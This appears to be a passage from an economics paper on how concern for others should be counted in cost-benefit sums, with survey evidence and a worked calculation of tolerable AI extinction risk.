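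Since extinction leaves no one to grieve, a sum that includes grief adds more for each death in an AI disaster with survivors.

#### From excluding malice to excluding all concern

In 1977 Harsanyi wanted to exclude only antisocial preferences: sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot create a duty to help that person hurt another. This argument gives no reason to exclude the woman's love for her sister, which is a form of goodwill.

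According to Ng, by 1995 Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones, presumably to avoid multiple counting. He still did not regard altruism as disguised selfishness. His 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* argues that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, and that any pleasure the parents get is secondary. If that is right, Ng would also leave out much parental concern. But Ng would still count a mother's grief for her child, which a rule against all external preferences might ignore.

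So the multiple-counting argument is the one that applies to benevolent concern, but only if the total already counts the other person's welfare at full weight.

Robert Goodin's essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986) defends removing some preferences before adding up the rest. One of his arguments is that society counts people's preferences out of respect for people, so it has no reason to honour a preference for degrading somebody. Like Harsanyi's argument from goodwill, this supports excluding malice and prejudice but not love.

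Another of Goodin's arguments can apply to love. He points out that people often censor themselves in public decisions, expressing only preferences they are prepared to defend to others. The woman may care far more about her sister than about a stranger without thinking that the government should. If so, leaving her favouritism out of the total respects her own view of how public decisions should be made. Harsanyi similarly distinguishes a person's personal preferences from their moral preferences, which give everyone's interests the same weight. If everyone reported their moral preferences, adding them up would not favour anyone.

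In a review quoted in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Fehr and Charness argue that welfare economics should take account of people's concern for things like equality of opportunity. But the 2025 paper also notes that some people may want more inequality. An analyst who includes social preferences therefore has to decide whether to include a preference for inequality, because the arithmetic of adding utilities doesn't determine which preferences to count.

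### Parents' love and children's welfare

Economists who study taxes on gifts and inheritances similarly disagree about whether a government that counts parents' full utility, including their concern for their children, should also count the children's utility directly. Parents already take their children's welfare into account when they decide how much to give them.

Suppose a parent gives a child's welfare half the weight of their own. If the government counts only the parent's utility, the child's welfare has a weight of 0.5. If it also adds the child's own utility, the weight rises to 1.5. If it adds up private welfare instead, the parent's and child's welfare each have a weight of 1.

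This affects whether the government should encourage gifts. The parent will stop giving when another dollar would do the child twice as much good as it would do the parent. A government that counts only the parent's utility has no reason to encourage larger gifts. One that adds up private welfare would subsidise gifts until a dollar did the parent and child equal good. One that adds the parent's full utility to the child's would go further, until a dollar did the child two-thirds as much good as it did the parent.

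Louis Kaplow argued in *A Note on Subsidizing Gifts* (1995) that givers only partly take into account the recipient's benefit from a gift, which can justify a subsidy. Farhi and Werning, in *Progressive Estate Taxation* (2010), found that a government that gives children direct weight should subsidise bequests, with smaller subsidies for larger ones. Both arguments depend on counting the children directly, but a government can do that without giving them extra weight, by counting them at full weight and leaving out what their parents want for them.

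Ng reaches the same conclusion about laws against parental neglect. Such laws should correct the neglect by making a child's welfare count as much as a parent's. Making it count for more would also be a mistake.

The choice of whose utilities to add could decide the fate of an AI policy under which today's adults give something up for their children. Suppose a slowdown lowers parents' own welfare by 100 units and raises their children's by 80, so total private welfare falls by 20. Suppose also that parents value a unit of their children's welfare half as much as a unit of their own. If the government adds the full utilities of both generations, the children's gain counts as 120 (80 for the children and 40 for the parents), and the slowdown passes. If it counts only the parents' utility, the gain counts as 40 and the slowdown fails by a wide margin.

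Over many generations, the extra weight may cancel out. In *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, Eden (2024) studies a social total that includes past, present and future generations, each of which cares about its descendants. Eden finds that if population growth is constant, this concern does not change how society ranks policies. For example, if every generation is the same size and gives its children's private welfare a weight of one half, each generation's private welfare counts 1.5 times, once in its own utility and half in its parents' utility.

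But the cancellation depends on including the dead. If the total starts with the oldest people now alive, they count once, while every later generation counts 1.5 times. Few governments would try to include what dead parents wanted for their children. It is simpler to leave parental concern out for everyone and decide separately how much weight to give future generations.

The extra weight also doesn't cancel out within a generation when some parents care more than others. Reichlin (2020) shows in *Social welfare, parental altruism, and inequality* that lasting differences in parents' altruism can lead to great inequality between families. A government that wants to limit this inequality has to favour the less altruistic families. Adding up full utilities has the opposite effect, because it gives the most weight to children whose parents love them most, and those children are also likely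 to inherit the most.

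## Measuring the altruistic part of a stated risk tolerance

An analyst adding up people's answers, in money or in utilities, has to know how much of each answer is concern for others and what kind of concern it is. Both depend largely on how the question is worded, because people's answers change with who they think will benefit and who will pay.

When Alice assumes that Bob will pay nothing, she offers $150 for the larger flat. When a researcher asks for the most she would pay if Bob had to pay the same amount, she says $100, because anything higher would leave them both worse off.

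If Alice wanted Bob to have a lounge but did not care about his money, she would say $150 both times. A researcher who asks both questions can therefore tell the two kinds of concern apart.

A public programme usually protects people who value it differently, so charging everyone the same leaves some better off and others worse off. *Altruism in cost-benefit analysis* (Johansson 1992) derived rules for different kinds of altruism and recommended ways for surveys to handle them. As Bergstrom describes the proposal, researchers should ask people what they would pay if the government charged everyone else what the programme was worth to each of them privately. A pure altruist would then state only her private value, as explained earlier, while someone who cared only about other people's safety would still add the full amount she would pay for it.

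The table shows how much the woman in the survey example would pay for a programme that removes a 1% extinction risk, assuming that everyone is like her and that she ignores the value of humanity continuing. In the last column, she cares about other people's safety as much as before, but a tax on all of them bothers her only a fifth as much as the same tax on herself (H = 0.2).

| What the researcher tells her to assume | Pure altruism | Only for others' safety | Mixed |
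|---|---|---|---|
| The programme protects only her | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| It protects everyone and only she pays | $154,000 | $154,000 | $154,000 |
| It protects everyone and everyone pays the same | $100,000 | $154,000 | $128,000 |
| It protects everyone and the others pay their private value | $100,000 | $154,000 | $134,000 |

When people are all alike, asking about an equal tax correctly gives the highest cost per person at which the programme leaves everyone better off, as does the multiplier derived earlier. In the mixed case, Johansson's wording gives slightly too high a figure, because people answer on the assumption that others would pay only $100,000. A programme costing $130,000 each would pass a test based on their $134,000 answers, yet everyone would gain $154,000 and lose $156,000, counting their concern about each other's tax.

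Johansson's wording works better when people differ. Suppose the lounge is worth only $40 to Bob, and Alice gives his welfare half the weight of her own while he cares only about himself. If they must pay equal amounts, Alice will go no higher than $80, because Bob would be paying more than the lounge is worth to him. Bob will go no higher than $40. Their answers add up to $120, although the flat is worth $140 to them privately. With Johansson's wording, Alice says $100 and the total is right. (If Bob cared about Alice as much as she cares about him, their equal-payment answers would be $80 and $60, and the errors would cancel.)

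The drawback is that respondents have to imagine a tax that no government could set, since no government knows what a programme is worth to each person. Someone who ignores the instruction may answer as if everyone else were getting the programme free. The researcher would then mistake pure altruism for concern about safety alone. The researcher could catch some of these cases by asking afterwards what the respondent thought other people would pay.

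### Questions about AI risk

A researcher could use the same approach to separate the motives behind people's tolerance of AI risk. These are possible questions:

| Who bears the risk and who gains | Question |
|---|---|
| You bear the risk and you gain | Advanced AI would bring you $500,000, with a one-time chance of killing you and nobody else. Nobody else's income or safety would change, and your family would have enough to live on. What is the highest chance you would accept? |
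| Everyone bears the risk and only you gain | Now suppose that everyone in the country would run the same chance of death, each person separately, but only you would receive the $500,000. What is the highest chance you would accept? |
| Everyone bears the risk and everyone gains | Now suppose that everyone would run this risk, each person separately, and everyone would receive $500,000. What is the highest chance you would accept? |
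| Only humanity's future is at risk | Suppose AI cannot harm anyone now alive, but there is a 1% chance that it will leave nobody alive 150 years from now. The government could remove this risk without making later generations richer or poorer. What is the most you would pay, once, if every adult paid the same? |

When everyone gains from the risk, refusing it means that everyone gives up the money. The woman would accept 5% if only she were at risk, and 3.25% if everyone were at risk but only she gained. If everyone gained too, she would accept 5% if she were purely altruistic, 3.25% if she cared only about others' survival, and 3.9% with the mixed concern in the table above. The researcher can calculate S and H from her three answers. Dividing 5 by 3.25 gives 1.54, so her S is 0.54, and dividing 3.9 by 3.25 gives 1.2, so her H is 0.2.

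In the questions about everyone's risk, each person faces the risk separately, so humanity survives whatever happens. A 1% risk would then kill about 3.4 million Americans, and a respondent might find that easier or harder to accept than a 1% chance that everybody dies. A researcher could find out by asking about both. In the question about humanity's future, nobody now alive is in danger and later generations lose nothing, so the woman's $16,000 needs no deduction for her sister or for what future people would give up.

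The same people should answer all the questions, because the right multiplier depends on how each person's concern for safety relates to their concern for money. But people may adjust an answer to look consistent with the previous one, so the order of the questions should vary.

In its *Review of Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2011), the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, wanted evidence that a survey's answers were valid, such as a scope test, which checks whether people offer to pay more for a larger reduction in risk. For small risks, they should offer about twice as much for twice the reduction. The board also advised against using surveys of willingness to accept, because their results often differ greatly from willingness to pay.

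A question about risk tolerance is a question about willingness to accept. The board's other reason for avoiding such questions was that most environmental rules make people pay for safety instead of compensating them for harm. That reason does not apply to a decision to deploy a risky AI system, so a researcher may need to ask about acceptance anyway. The researcher could check the answers by also asking people what they would pay to remove the risk. Someone who would pay at most $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, but would accept no more than a 0.5% risk in return for $500,000, is probably not treating the two questions as the same trade.

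### Surveys about injuries and road deaths

Viscusi, Magat and Forrest asked people in Greensboro about their own risk and other people's risk in different ways. They valued the respondent's own safety by describing a safer product, and everyone's by describing an advertising campaign that would reduce the risk equally across a larger population. These questions produced the multiples of about five for the state and six for the country.

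The United States had nearly forty times as many people as North Carolina, yet respondents valued protecting the whole country only about a fifth more than protecting the state. If these answers measured concern for each person protected, an injury in another state would matter to them well under a hundredth as much as one in their own. It seems more likely that many respondents were offering what felt like a suitable contribution to a good cause. An analyst therefore should not work out an amount per stranger from such a survey and multiply it by the world's population.

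The multiple of five is also hard to interpret without knowing what respondents assumed about other people's payments. A pure altruist might offer five times her private value if she alone paid for the campaign, but only her private value if everyone paid the same.

Surveys in which everyone pays have often produced the opposite result. *The value of private safety versus the value of public safety* (Johannesson, Johansson and O'Connor, 1996) offered one group of people a safety device for their own cars and another group a programme of road improvements that would reduce risk by the same amount. People would pay more for the device. The researchers showed that some kinds of altruist could prefer to pay for private safety, but still found the result surprising.

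#### The Örebro survey

Andersson and Lindberg examined this puzzle in more detail. In 1998 they posted a survey to 1,950 people in the Swedish city of Örebro, and 55% of those it reached completed it. Respondents were told that traffic in the city killed or severely injured about 2 in every 10,000 inhabitants each year. Some were asked whether they would rent a device that would eliminate this risk for themselves, and others whether they would rent one for a child, their whole household, or a relative or friend. A separate group was asked about paying an annual fee for a city programme that would eliminate the risk for everybody, and the instructions emphasised that everyone else in the city would have to pay too. Each person said yes or no to a single price, in most cases between 200 and 20,000 kronor a year (then about $25 to $2,500).

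People cared about some others. Depending on the statistical method, they valued a child's safety two to three times as highly as their own, and a relative's or friend's safety at 33–51% of their own. But they valued the city programme only 33–57% as much as the private device, even though the programme would have protected them equally well and everyone else in the city too.

Selfishness cannot explain the low figure, because selfish people would pay the same for the programme as for the device. The figure could reflect concern for others' money, if respondents thought other people would pay more in fees than the programme was worth to them. But it could also reflect a belief that a city would run the programme badly, or a reluctance to contribute unless others do. Some people also enjoy giving a present to someone they know and get no such pleasure from paying a fee. With so many possible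 explanations, an analyst cannot find the altruistic part of an answer by subtracting the private value from the public one, which in Örebro would give a negative number.

The survey also tested motives directly. Between 19% and 24% of respondents would rent the device for a relative or friend at the price offered. The researchers then asked these people whether they would instead buy a voucher of the same value, which the recipient could spend on the device or on anything else. A pure altruist should have no objection, because the recipient can still choose the device. Only 14–18% of those asked agreed, or 2.7–4.3% of the whole sample.

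This suggests that most of the concern was for safety. It is not proof, since people might refuse because a voucher seems a poor present, and Andersson and Lindberg say they cannot rule out pure altruism. They report a similar pattern in the nicotine patch experiment described earlier, where 81% of the students who were willing to donate patches would have given less if the donation had been in money.

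The Örebro answers also fail an informal scope test. Respondents valued the safety of their whole household at 1.7 to 1.85 times their own, which is less than the value a separate group put on the safety of one child. Almost all those asked about a child were mothers, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Andersson and Lindberg did not recommend their money values for policy use, though they thought the comparisons between the groups were more reliable.

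#### Estimating the multiplier

Long tried to measure the two quantities the multiplier depends on, concern for others' safety and concern for others' wealth. A survey company asked 500 people about their concern for family, friends, co-workers, acquaintances, and strangers in the United States and abroad, and for people of different ages. Respondents showed considerably more concern for others' safety than for their wealth. For a policy that protects everyone equally, Long estimates a multiplier of 1.57, which would raise a VSL of $10 million to $15.7 million. If all of AI's gains were extra income, the same multiplier would lower a risk tolerance of 5% to about 3.2%.

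Long's design fits the theory better than a comparison of private and public programmes, because Long asked about safety and wealth separately. But the result depends on very small numbers. If a respondent's weight for each American stranger is out by one in a billion, total concern across 340 million people is out by 0.34, which is more than half of the adjustment Long found. Few people can report their feelings about a stranger that precisely. The estimate is useful evidence that safety-focused concern is common, but an analyst should test a range of multipliers instead of relying on 1.57.

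In *The Limits of Self-Interest*, Finkel asked about decisions on a national scale, whereas the usual VSL study examines tiny personal trades, such as $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Finkel chose this scale because a major regulation may cost between $10 million and $1 billion and prevent between ten and ten thousand deaths. In an online survey in mid-2012, 744 Americans considered whether they would want to contribute to a national programme that would cost a stated amount and reduce deaths from a particular hazard by a stated number.

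Finkel acknowledges that these answers cannot separate concern for others' safety from concern for their overall welfare, so some double counting may remain. There may be less than in answers about a personal donation, because respondents knew the programme would cost the whole country money, and a pure altruist could take the cost to others into account.

The answers also need to be combined differently. Someone who thinks the country should spend up to $1 billion to prevent 100 deaths has already weighed everyone's lives against everyone's money, and has arrived at $10 million per life. If a thousand people say the same, the value is still $10 million. Adding up their judgements as if they were personal payments would count each life a thousand times, which averaging avoids. The same is true of opinions about the AI risk that society should accept, which are closer to Harsanyi's moral preferences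 than to the private values in a cost-benefit sum.

### What governments spend on asteroids

Hypothetical questions give varied results, so it would help to know what people actually pay to prevent extinction. Chevalier uses asteroid defence as a test. An asteroid could kill everyone, as AI might, and no country can deflect one for its own citizens alone.

Chevalier starts from official estimates that an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation will hit the Earth about once in 700,000 years, and one large enough to destroy a city or cause a similar local disaster about once in 20,000 years. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so about one in fifty of the smaller impacts would hit it. Together, the two dangers pose a risk to the country of about 2.4 in a million each year. Chevalier guesses that American efforts since 2015, including a 2022 mission that changed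 an asteroid's path, have halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million, or about 4,100 fewer expected deaths in a population of 340 million. The efforts cost at most about $3 billion, which gives the figure mentioned earlier of around $0.75 million per life saved, compared with the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies.

If Americans wanted their government to act on strong concern for other people and for humanity's future, spending should be above the figure for private values, but it is a tenth of that figure. The calculation leaves out foreigners, and including them makes the gap much wider. If the larger asteroid would kill all eight billion people, halving that risk for ten years prevents about 57,000 expected deaths, at roughly $50,000 each.

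The two explanations already mentioned are indifference to extinction and the public's trouble with tiny probabilities, which Chevalier thinks may limit the pressure on politicians to spend more. The public does support asteroid defence. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said it should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% said NASA should not do it. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, since a successful deflection protects everyone. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend hardly anything.

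The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk as much as the last one did. If extra spending has diminishing returns, a government may sensibly stop early. Buying only one $20 smoke alarm doesn't show that a family places a low value on its members' lives, because a second alarm might add very little protection. Chevalier notes that allowing for diminishing returns, or for the possibility that the 2022 mission was more successful than planners expected, would raise the implied value of a life, though probably not to the usual VSL. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much politicians will spend than of how much citizens care.

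The response to COVID-19 gives a similar figure. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* notes that the United States in effect spent about 4% of its national income, through lost economic activity, against a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At 2020 income levels that was around $2,600 per person. If the response had removed the whole risk, Americans would have paid a little under $0.9 million per life saved. The true figure was higher because many people died anyway, and the victims were mostly old. As with asteroids, the total doesn't show how much people gave up for their own safety and how much for others'.

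### What polls about AI ask

Most surveys of AI risk don't measure risk tolerance. Many ask how likely people think a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of this question with an audience at Harvard University, whose mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. These estimates don't measure what risk people would accept, since someone who thinks the risk is 50% may have the same tolerance, such as 2%, as someone who thinks it is 5%.

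We cannot infer people's risk tolerance from their political priorities either. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the voters who thought extinction was likely but did not name AI may accept the risk. Others may think politicians can do nothing about it, or may not have considered what extinction would mean for them.

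Other polls ask about harm without specifying who would suffer it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents to rate the impact of human extinction "for society", on a scale from negligible to catastrophic, and then to choose between speeding up AI, slowing it down, pausing it and keeping the current pace. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% of Australians thought AI's potential risks to society outweighed its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024. A respondent could reasonably include or leave out herself, her family and future generations when answering either question about society. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development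 but not stop it. A wish to slow AI could come from fear for oneself, concern for others or both.

A survey of 933 Australians in 2025 comes closest to measuring risk tolerance. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, and that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

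The refusal to accept a 1% risk is hard to explain by concern for living people. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, someone with 40 years left who cared only about the length of her own life would accept a risk of up to a third for another 20 years. Concern for other people's survival wouldn't lower that limit, because they would get the extra years too. Those who refused may have been thinking of humanity's future, but they may also have doubted that AI could deliver the benefits, or objected to gambling with everyone's lives at any odds.

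Support for a ten-year delay could be entirely selfish. Under the assumptions used earlier for cures, in which AI halves the death rate whenever it arrives, a selfish person would be almost exactly indifferent. She could expect the equivalent of about 63.3 years of life with or without the delay, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. A selfish person who expected slightly smaller benefits from AI would favour the delay.

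Noetel reports majority support for even a 50-year delay, which is more suggestive of altruism. Under the same assumptions and for the same reduction in risk, that delay would leave a selfish person with the equivalent of about 56 years instead of 63, and many respondents would die before AI arrived. Some may therefore have been thinking of their children or later generations, although people who expect little benefit from AI would not mind waiting either.

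None of these surveys separates concern for oneself from concern for others. An analyst adding up the Australian results could not tell whether to count the answers in full, reduce them, or treat them as opinions about what society should do. Asking the same people about a risk to themselves alone would be an easy improvement.

### What agencies do with altruism

The EPA has addressed the problem more openly than most agencies. In a passage that Finkel quotes, it recommended trying to isolate safety-focused altruism. It suggested telling respondents how a policy would improve other people's health and asking them to assume that everyone else would pay a tax equal to, in Johansson's wording, "their private willingness to pay for the policy".

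In December 2010, EPA economists issued a draft paper on valuing reductions in the risk of death, and asked the EPA Science Advisory Board how to treat altruism. The board replied in 2011 that theory clearly supported counting paternalistic altruism, such as safety-focused concern, but did not require counting pure altruism. It added that preferences about how a policy distributes its benefits and costs should count. But it found that economists could not yet measure the two kinds of altruism separately, and saw little evidence that altruism had much effect on what people would pay. It advised EPA, for the time being, to include estimates of willingness to pay for both public and private safety "without distinguishing between the two".

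This advice is easy to follow, but the result then depends on which studies are available. Suppose the private VSL is $10 million and an analyst averages it with one public estimate. If the public estimate is five times the private one, as in Greensboro, the average is $30 million. If it is a third of the private one, as in the lowest Örebro result, the average is about $6.7 million. Neither average would be the correct value under the board's own theory, since both public estimates mix safety-focused concern with pure altruism and with opinions about the programme itself. The board is more cautious in the detailed part of its report than in the summary. There it suggests first checking how much the public or private setting matters and, if the difference is large, using only studies that match the policy or adjusting the others.

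A Swedish example shows that the choice can affect an official figure. Andersson and Lindberg report that another study in Örebro, by Hultkrantz and colleagues, estimated the VSL at 54 million kronor when people valued a private device and 20 million when they valued a public programme. Swedish authorities used that study to revise their official value to 21 million kronor. That is close to the public estimate and less than half the private one, so a road improvement worth building at the private value could easily not be worth building at the official one.

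In the current edition of its guidelines, from 2024, EPA prefers willingness to pay as the measure of benefits because it gives "a full accounting of individual preferences". The guidelines also allow for non-use values, such as the value people place on the existence of a species or an ecosystem, and list surveys as the way to measure them. Taken literally, a full accounting would include concern for other people. But the agency's central VSL comes mostly from wage studies and contains little of that concern. In practice, EPA has stayed close to private values, though its guidelines and science advisers would allow it to include more.

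EPA used a VSL of $12 million in recent rules, according to Milford. But its decision to stop putting money values on some health benefits has already affected several rules. In January 2026 it published weaker emission standards for the gas turbines that power some data centres, and estimated industry's costs but put no money value on the health effects. It did the same when it finalised standards for waste incinerators that were weaker than those it had proposed, and it left out the health effects of a proposal to relax controls on ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Those analyses put no money value on people's own safety or on their concern for the safety of others.

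## A worked calculation for an AI programme with a small extinction risk

An invented example with three people can show how much the treatment of concern for others changes the answer. A government must decide whether to deploy an AI system that would raise Ann's income by $200,000, Ben's by $100,000 and Cal's by $30,000, but might kill all three. Each values their own life at $10 million, so each counts every percentage point of risk as a $100,000 loss.

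If they counted only themselves, Ann would accept a risk of up to 2%, Ben 1% and Cal 0.3%. Their gains total $330,000 and their lives are valued at $30 million in total, so their joint limit is $330,000 divided by $30 million, or 1.1%. At that risk Ann is $90,000 ahead, Ben is $10,000 behind and Cal is $80,000 behind, so Ann's net gain would compensate the other two.

The joint limit is the gains divided by the cost of the risk. Concern for others can change the gains, the cost or both.

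### How concern for others changes the limit

Suppose all three are pure altruists who give each other person's welfare 0.2 of the weight they give their own. Ann now counts gains of $226,000, which is her own $200,000 plus a fifth of the $130,000 that Ben and Cal receive together. Each percentage point of risk costs her $140,000, so her limit falls to 1.61%. By the same calculation, Ben's limit rises slightly to 1.04% and Cal's more than doubles to 0.64%. The three full valuations add up to gains of $462,000 and a cost of $420,000 per percentage point. Both are 40% higher than before, so the joint limit is still 1.1%.

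These individual limits matter if one person makes the decision. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy transformative AI. If Ann decided alone and paid no compensation, she would accept an extinction risk of up to 1.61%, even as an altruist. At that risk, Cal would be about $131,000 worse off, counting only his own gains and losses.

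If the three care about each other's survival but not each other's money, the cost is still $420,000 per percentage point and the gains are only $330,000, so the joint limit is 0.79%. This limit is right for them because their concern meets Jones-Lee's condition for counting it in full. If they also gave each other's money a weight of 0.1, the limit would be 0.94%.

An analyst can also arrive at 0.79% by mistake. Suppose the three are pure altruists, and the analyst takes the gains from an economic forecast and the cost of the risk from a survey about a safety programme. The forecast gives each person's own gains, which total $330,000. The survey answers include concern for the others' lives, so they total $420,000 per percentage point of risk. The analyst would reject a system with a 0.9% risk, although it could make everybody better off. At 0.9%, the three have a combined net gain of $60,000,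 and if Ann gave Ben $10,000 and Cal $80,000, each of them would gain $20,000 overall.

The opposite mistake is to count the pure altruists' pleasure at each other's gains but not their concern for each other's lives. That gives a risk limit of 1.54%. At that limit, the three would gain $330,000, but the risk would cost them $462,000.

Concern can also be unequal. Suppose Ben and Cal each give Ann's welfare half the weight of their own, and nobody has any other concern for others. In a sum of everyone's full valuations, Ann's gains and her life both count twice, and the limit rises to 1.33% because Ann gains most from AI. But above a risk of 1.1%, no division of the money could leave all three better off, even counting Ben's and Cal's concern for Ann. Each of them would give up at most 50 cents for Ann to gain a dollar, so together they would never accept a private loss larger than her gain.

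Finally, suppose that each of them values avoiding extinction at another $1 million because they want humanity to continue, and that AI would not otherwise affect future people. This adds $10,000 per person to the cost of each percentage point of extinction risk and lowers the limit to 1.0%. The limit would also be 1.0% if the analyst instead added $3 million directly for the same future people, but including both amounts lowers it to 0.92%.

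| What the analyst counts | Gains | Cost per percentage point of risk | Joint limit | When this is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private values | $330,000 | $300,000 | 1.1% | People are selfish or purely altruistic |
| Concern for others' gains and lives | $462,000 | $420,000 | 1.1% | People are purely altruistic and equally concerned for each other |
| Concern for others' lives only | $330,000 | $420,000 | 0.79% | People do not care about others' money |
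| Concern for others' gains only | $462,000 | $300,000 | 1.54% | People do not care about others' survival |
| Extra weight for Ann | $530,000 | $400,000 | 1.33% | There is a separate reason to count Ann twice |
| Private values and payments for humanity's future | $330,000 | $330,000 | 1.0% | The payments are not for anyone already counted |
| The same, plus a direct value for future people | $330,000 | $360,000 | 0.92% | The payments and the direct value are for different things |

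### Checking a published sum

Readers can check any published sum for these errors. The checks below start with who is included in the total, because readers need to know that to tell whether an entry is a duplicate.

1. List everyone whose own gains and losses are in the total. An error is likely if the total covers the whole world and also includes a payment for concern about other countries. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, so Americans' concern for foreigners would add something new to their sum. They also imagine a $1 trillion measure that is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries sharing the cost. A sum for that group would include what the measure is worth to each country's own citizens, and adding Americans' concern for them could count their lives twice.

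2. Find out where the value of a life comes from. If it comes from wages, it is mostly private. If it is far above $10 million, or comes from a survey about a public programme, it probably includes concern for others. *Altruism and the Statistical Value of Human Life for Policy and Regulation*, for example, concludes that the usual values are too low by a factor of two to three. In the three-person example, that adjustment would lower the limit to between 0.37% and 0.55%. The paper estimates Jones-Lee's multiplier, so an analyst who uses its figure should not add a separate payment for other people's survival.

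3. Compare the treatment of gains and losses. One test is to double everybody's concern for each other. If people are pure altruists, the limit should not move. In the example it stays at 1.1%, but the sum that counts concern only for others' lives falls from 0.79% to 0.61%. Lives that AI saves need the same treatment as lives it puts at risk. If half of the three people's gains came from a lower risk of dying from disease, doubling the value of a life would give a limit of 0.83%. Applying the higher value only to deaths from AI would give 0.55%.

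4. Exchange two people's gains and see whether the limit changes. If Ann and Cal swap, private values still give 1.1%, but the sum with extra weight for Ann falls from 1.33% to 0.9%. In a real sum, a reader could do the same with two groups of equal size whose members put the same value on their own lives. If the limit changes, the sum gives one group more weight than the other, and the analyst should explain why.

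5. Look for future people in more than one place. A survey that mentions extinction may already include them, as may a model with no end date. Growiec and Prettner add up welfare over an unlimited future, so later generations are already in their total, with less weight the later they live. Adding what people would pay for humanity to continue could count those generations again. Jones's calculation with a term for future generations passes this check.

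6. Compare the size of the risk with the risks that researchers used to measure the value of a life. Those are often around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's measures would cut each American's risk by at least 5.5 in 10,000, which is fairly close. Jones values the removal of a risk of 100 in 10,000. The warning sign is a sum that multiplies an ordinary VSL by a risk of several percent or more.

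### When the risk is large

In the example, each percentage point of risk always costs a person $100,000. This cannot hold at every level of risk, since it implies that Ann would accept certain death for $10 million.

The assumption matters more as the gain grows. Suppose Ann has $2 million to spend over the rest of her life, her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of that amount, and she still values small risks at $10 million per life. For a gain of $200,000, she would accept a risk of 1.87%, close to the 2% given by the simple calculation. For a gain of $2 million, she would accept about 12% instead of 20%, and for $10 million, about 26% instead of 100%.

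If extra money loses its value faster, some risks may be too large for any amount of money to justify. Economists measure how quickly the value of extra money declines with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. If it were 2 for Ann and everything else stayed the same, she would refuse any risk above about 17%, however much she gained. If Cal were like her, Ann could not compensate him for a larger risk even if AI made her a billionaire. The joint limit would then depend on the person who was hardest to compensate, not on the total gains.

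Willingness to pay also stops rising in proportion to risk, because people have only so much money. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2018), in *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, estimated this effect by fitting a model to data on American households. They found an average VSL of $8.35 million, but the most people would pay to avoid certain, immediate death averaged only $447,000. Multiplying that VSL by a 10% risk gives $835,000, almost twice what people would pay to avoid certain death. They conclude that the VSL is suitable for valuing small changes in risk across large populations, but not for valuing a whole life.

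This does not mean that a 10% risk of extinction is unimportant. Growiec and Prettner find that society should be willing to give up 70% or more of its consumption, every year, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In their model, AI otherwise brings rapid and permanent growth. With growth of 30% a year, future welfare discounted at 3% a year and logarithmic satisfaction, their formula for the share worth giving up is approximately

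1 − e<sup>−20.8p</sup>

where p is the risk. This gives 87.5% for a 10% risk and about 19% for a 1% risk. Removing ten times as much risk is therefore worth less than five times as much. If an analyst multiplied the value for a 1% risk by ten, the answer would be almost twice everything people consume.

The model also assumes a high value of life. Growiec and Prettner's published results imply that they set present consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. In the logarithmic case, this makes a year of life worth almost 11 times a year's consumption. Jones values about forty remaining years of life at 180 times annual consumption, or about 4.5 times for each year. Using 4.5 in Growiec and Prettner's formula would lower the value of removing a 10% risk from 87.5% to about 77% of consumption, so the main finding would still hold.

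Their estimate of how much risk society should tolerate is much less robust. With the same growth and discount rates, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of 45% in the logarithmic case but only 0.28% when relative risk aversion is 1.5, the level they prefer. At that level, the model assumes people already have 99.5% of the greatest satisfaction that consumption could bring, so AI can add almost nothing. It also implies that a year of life is worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. The 0.28% limit therefore reflects an extreme assumption about the value of life and is not directly comparable with limits based on a VSL of $10 million.

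The range from 0.28% to 45% is far wider than in the three-person example, where different treatments of altruism gave limits between 0.79% and 1.54%. For a programme with large gains and risks, an analyst may learn more by testing assumptions about the value of money than by refining the estimate of altruism.

Simple multiplication can be inaccurate even for a 1% risk if the response would use up much of people's income. Jones's simplified formula puts the suggested spending on reducing a 1% risk at 40% of national income, whereas the full model puts it at 15.8%. For a 0.5% risk, the two answers are closer, at about 10% and 8.3%.

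### Families and the value of a life

An ordinary VSL may also include some concern for other people. A worker with children may demand extra pay for a dangerous job partly because the children depend on the worker's income. If everyone dies at once, no children are left to support, and the sum already includes their deaths separately.

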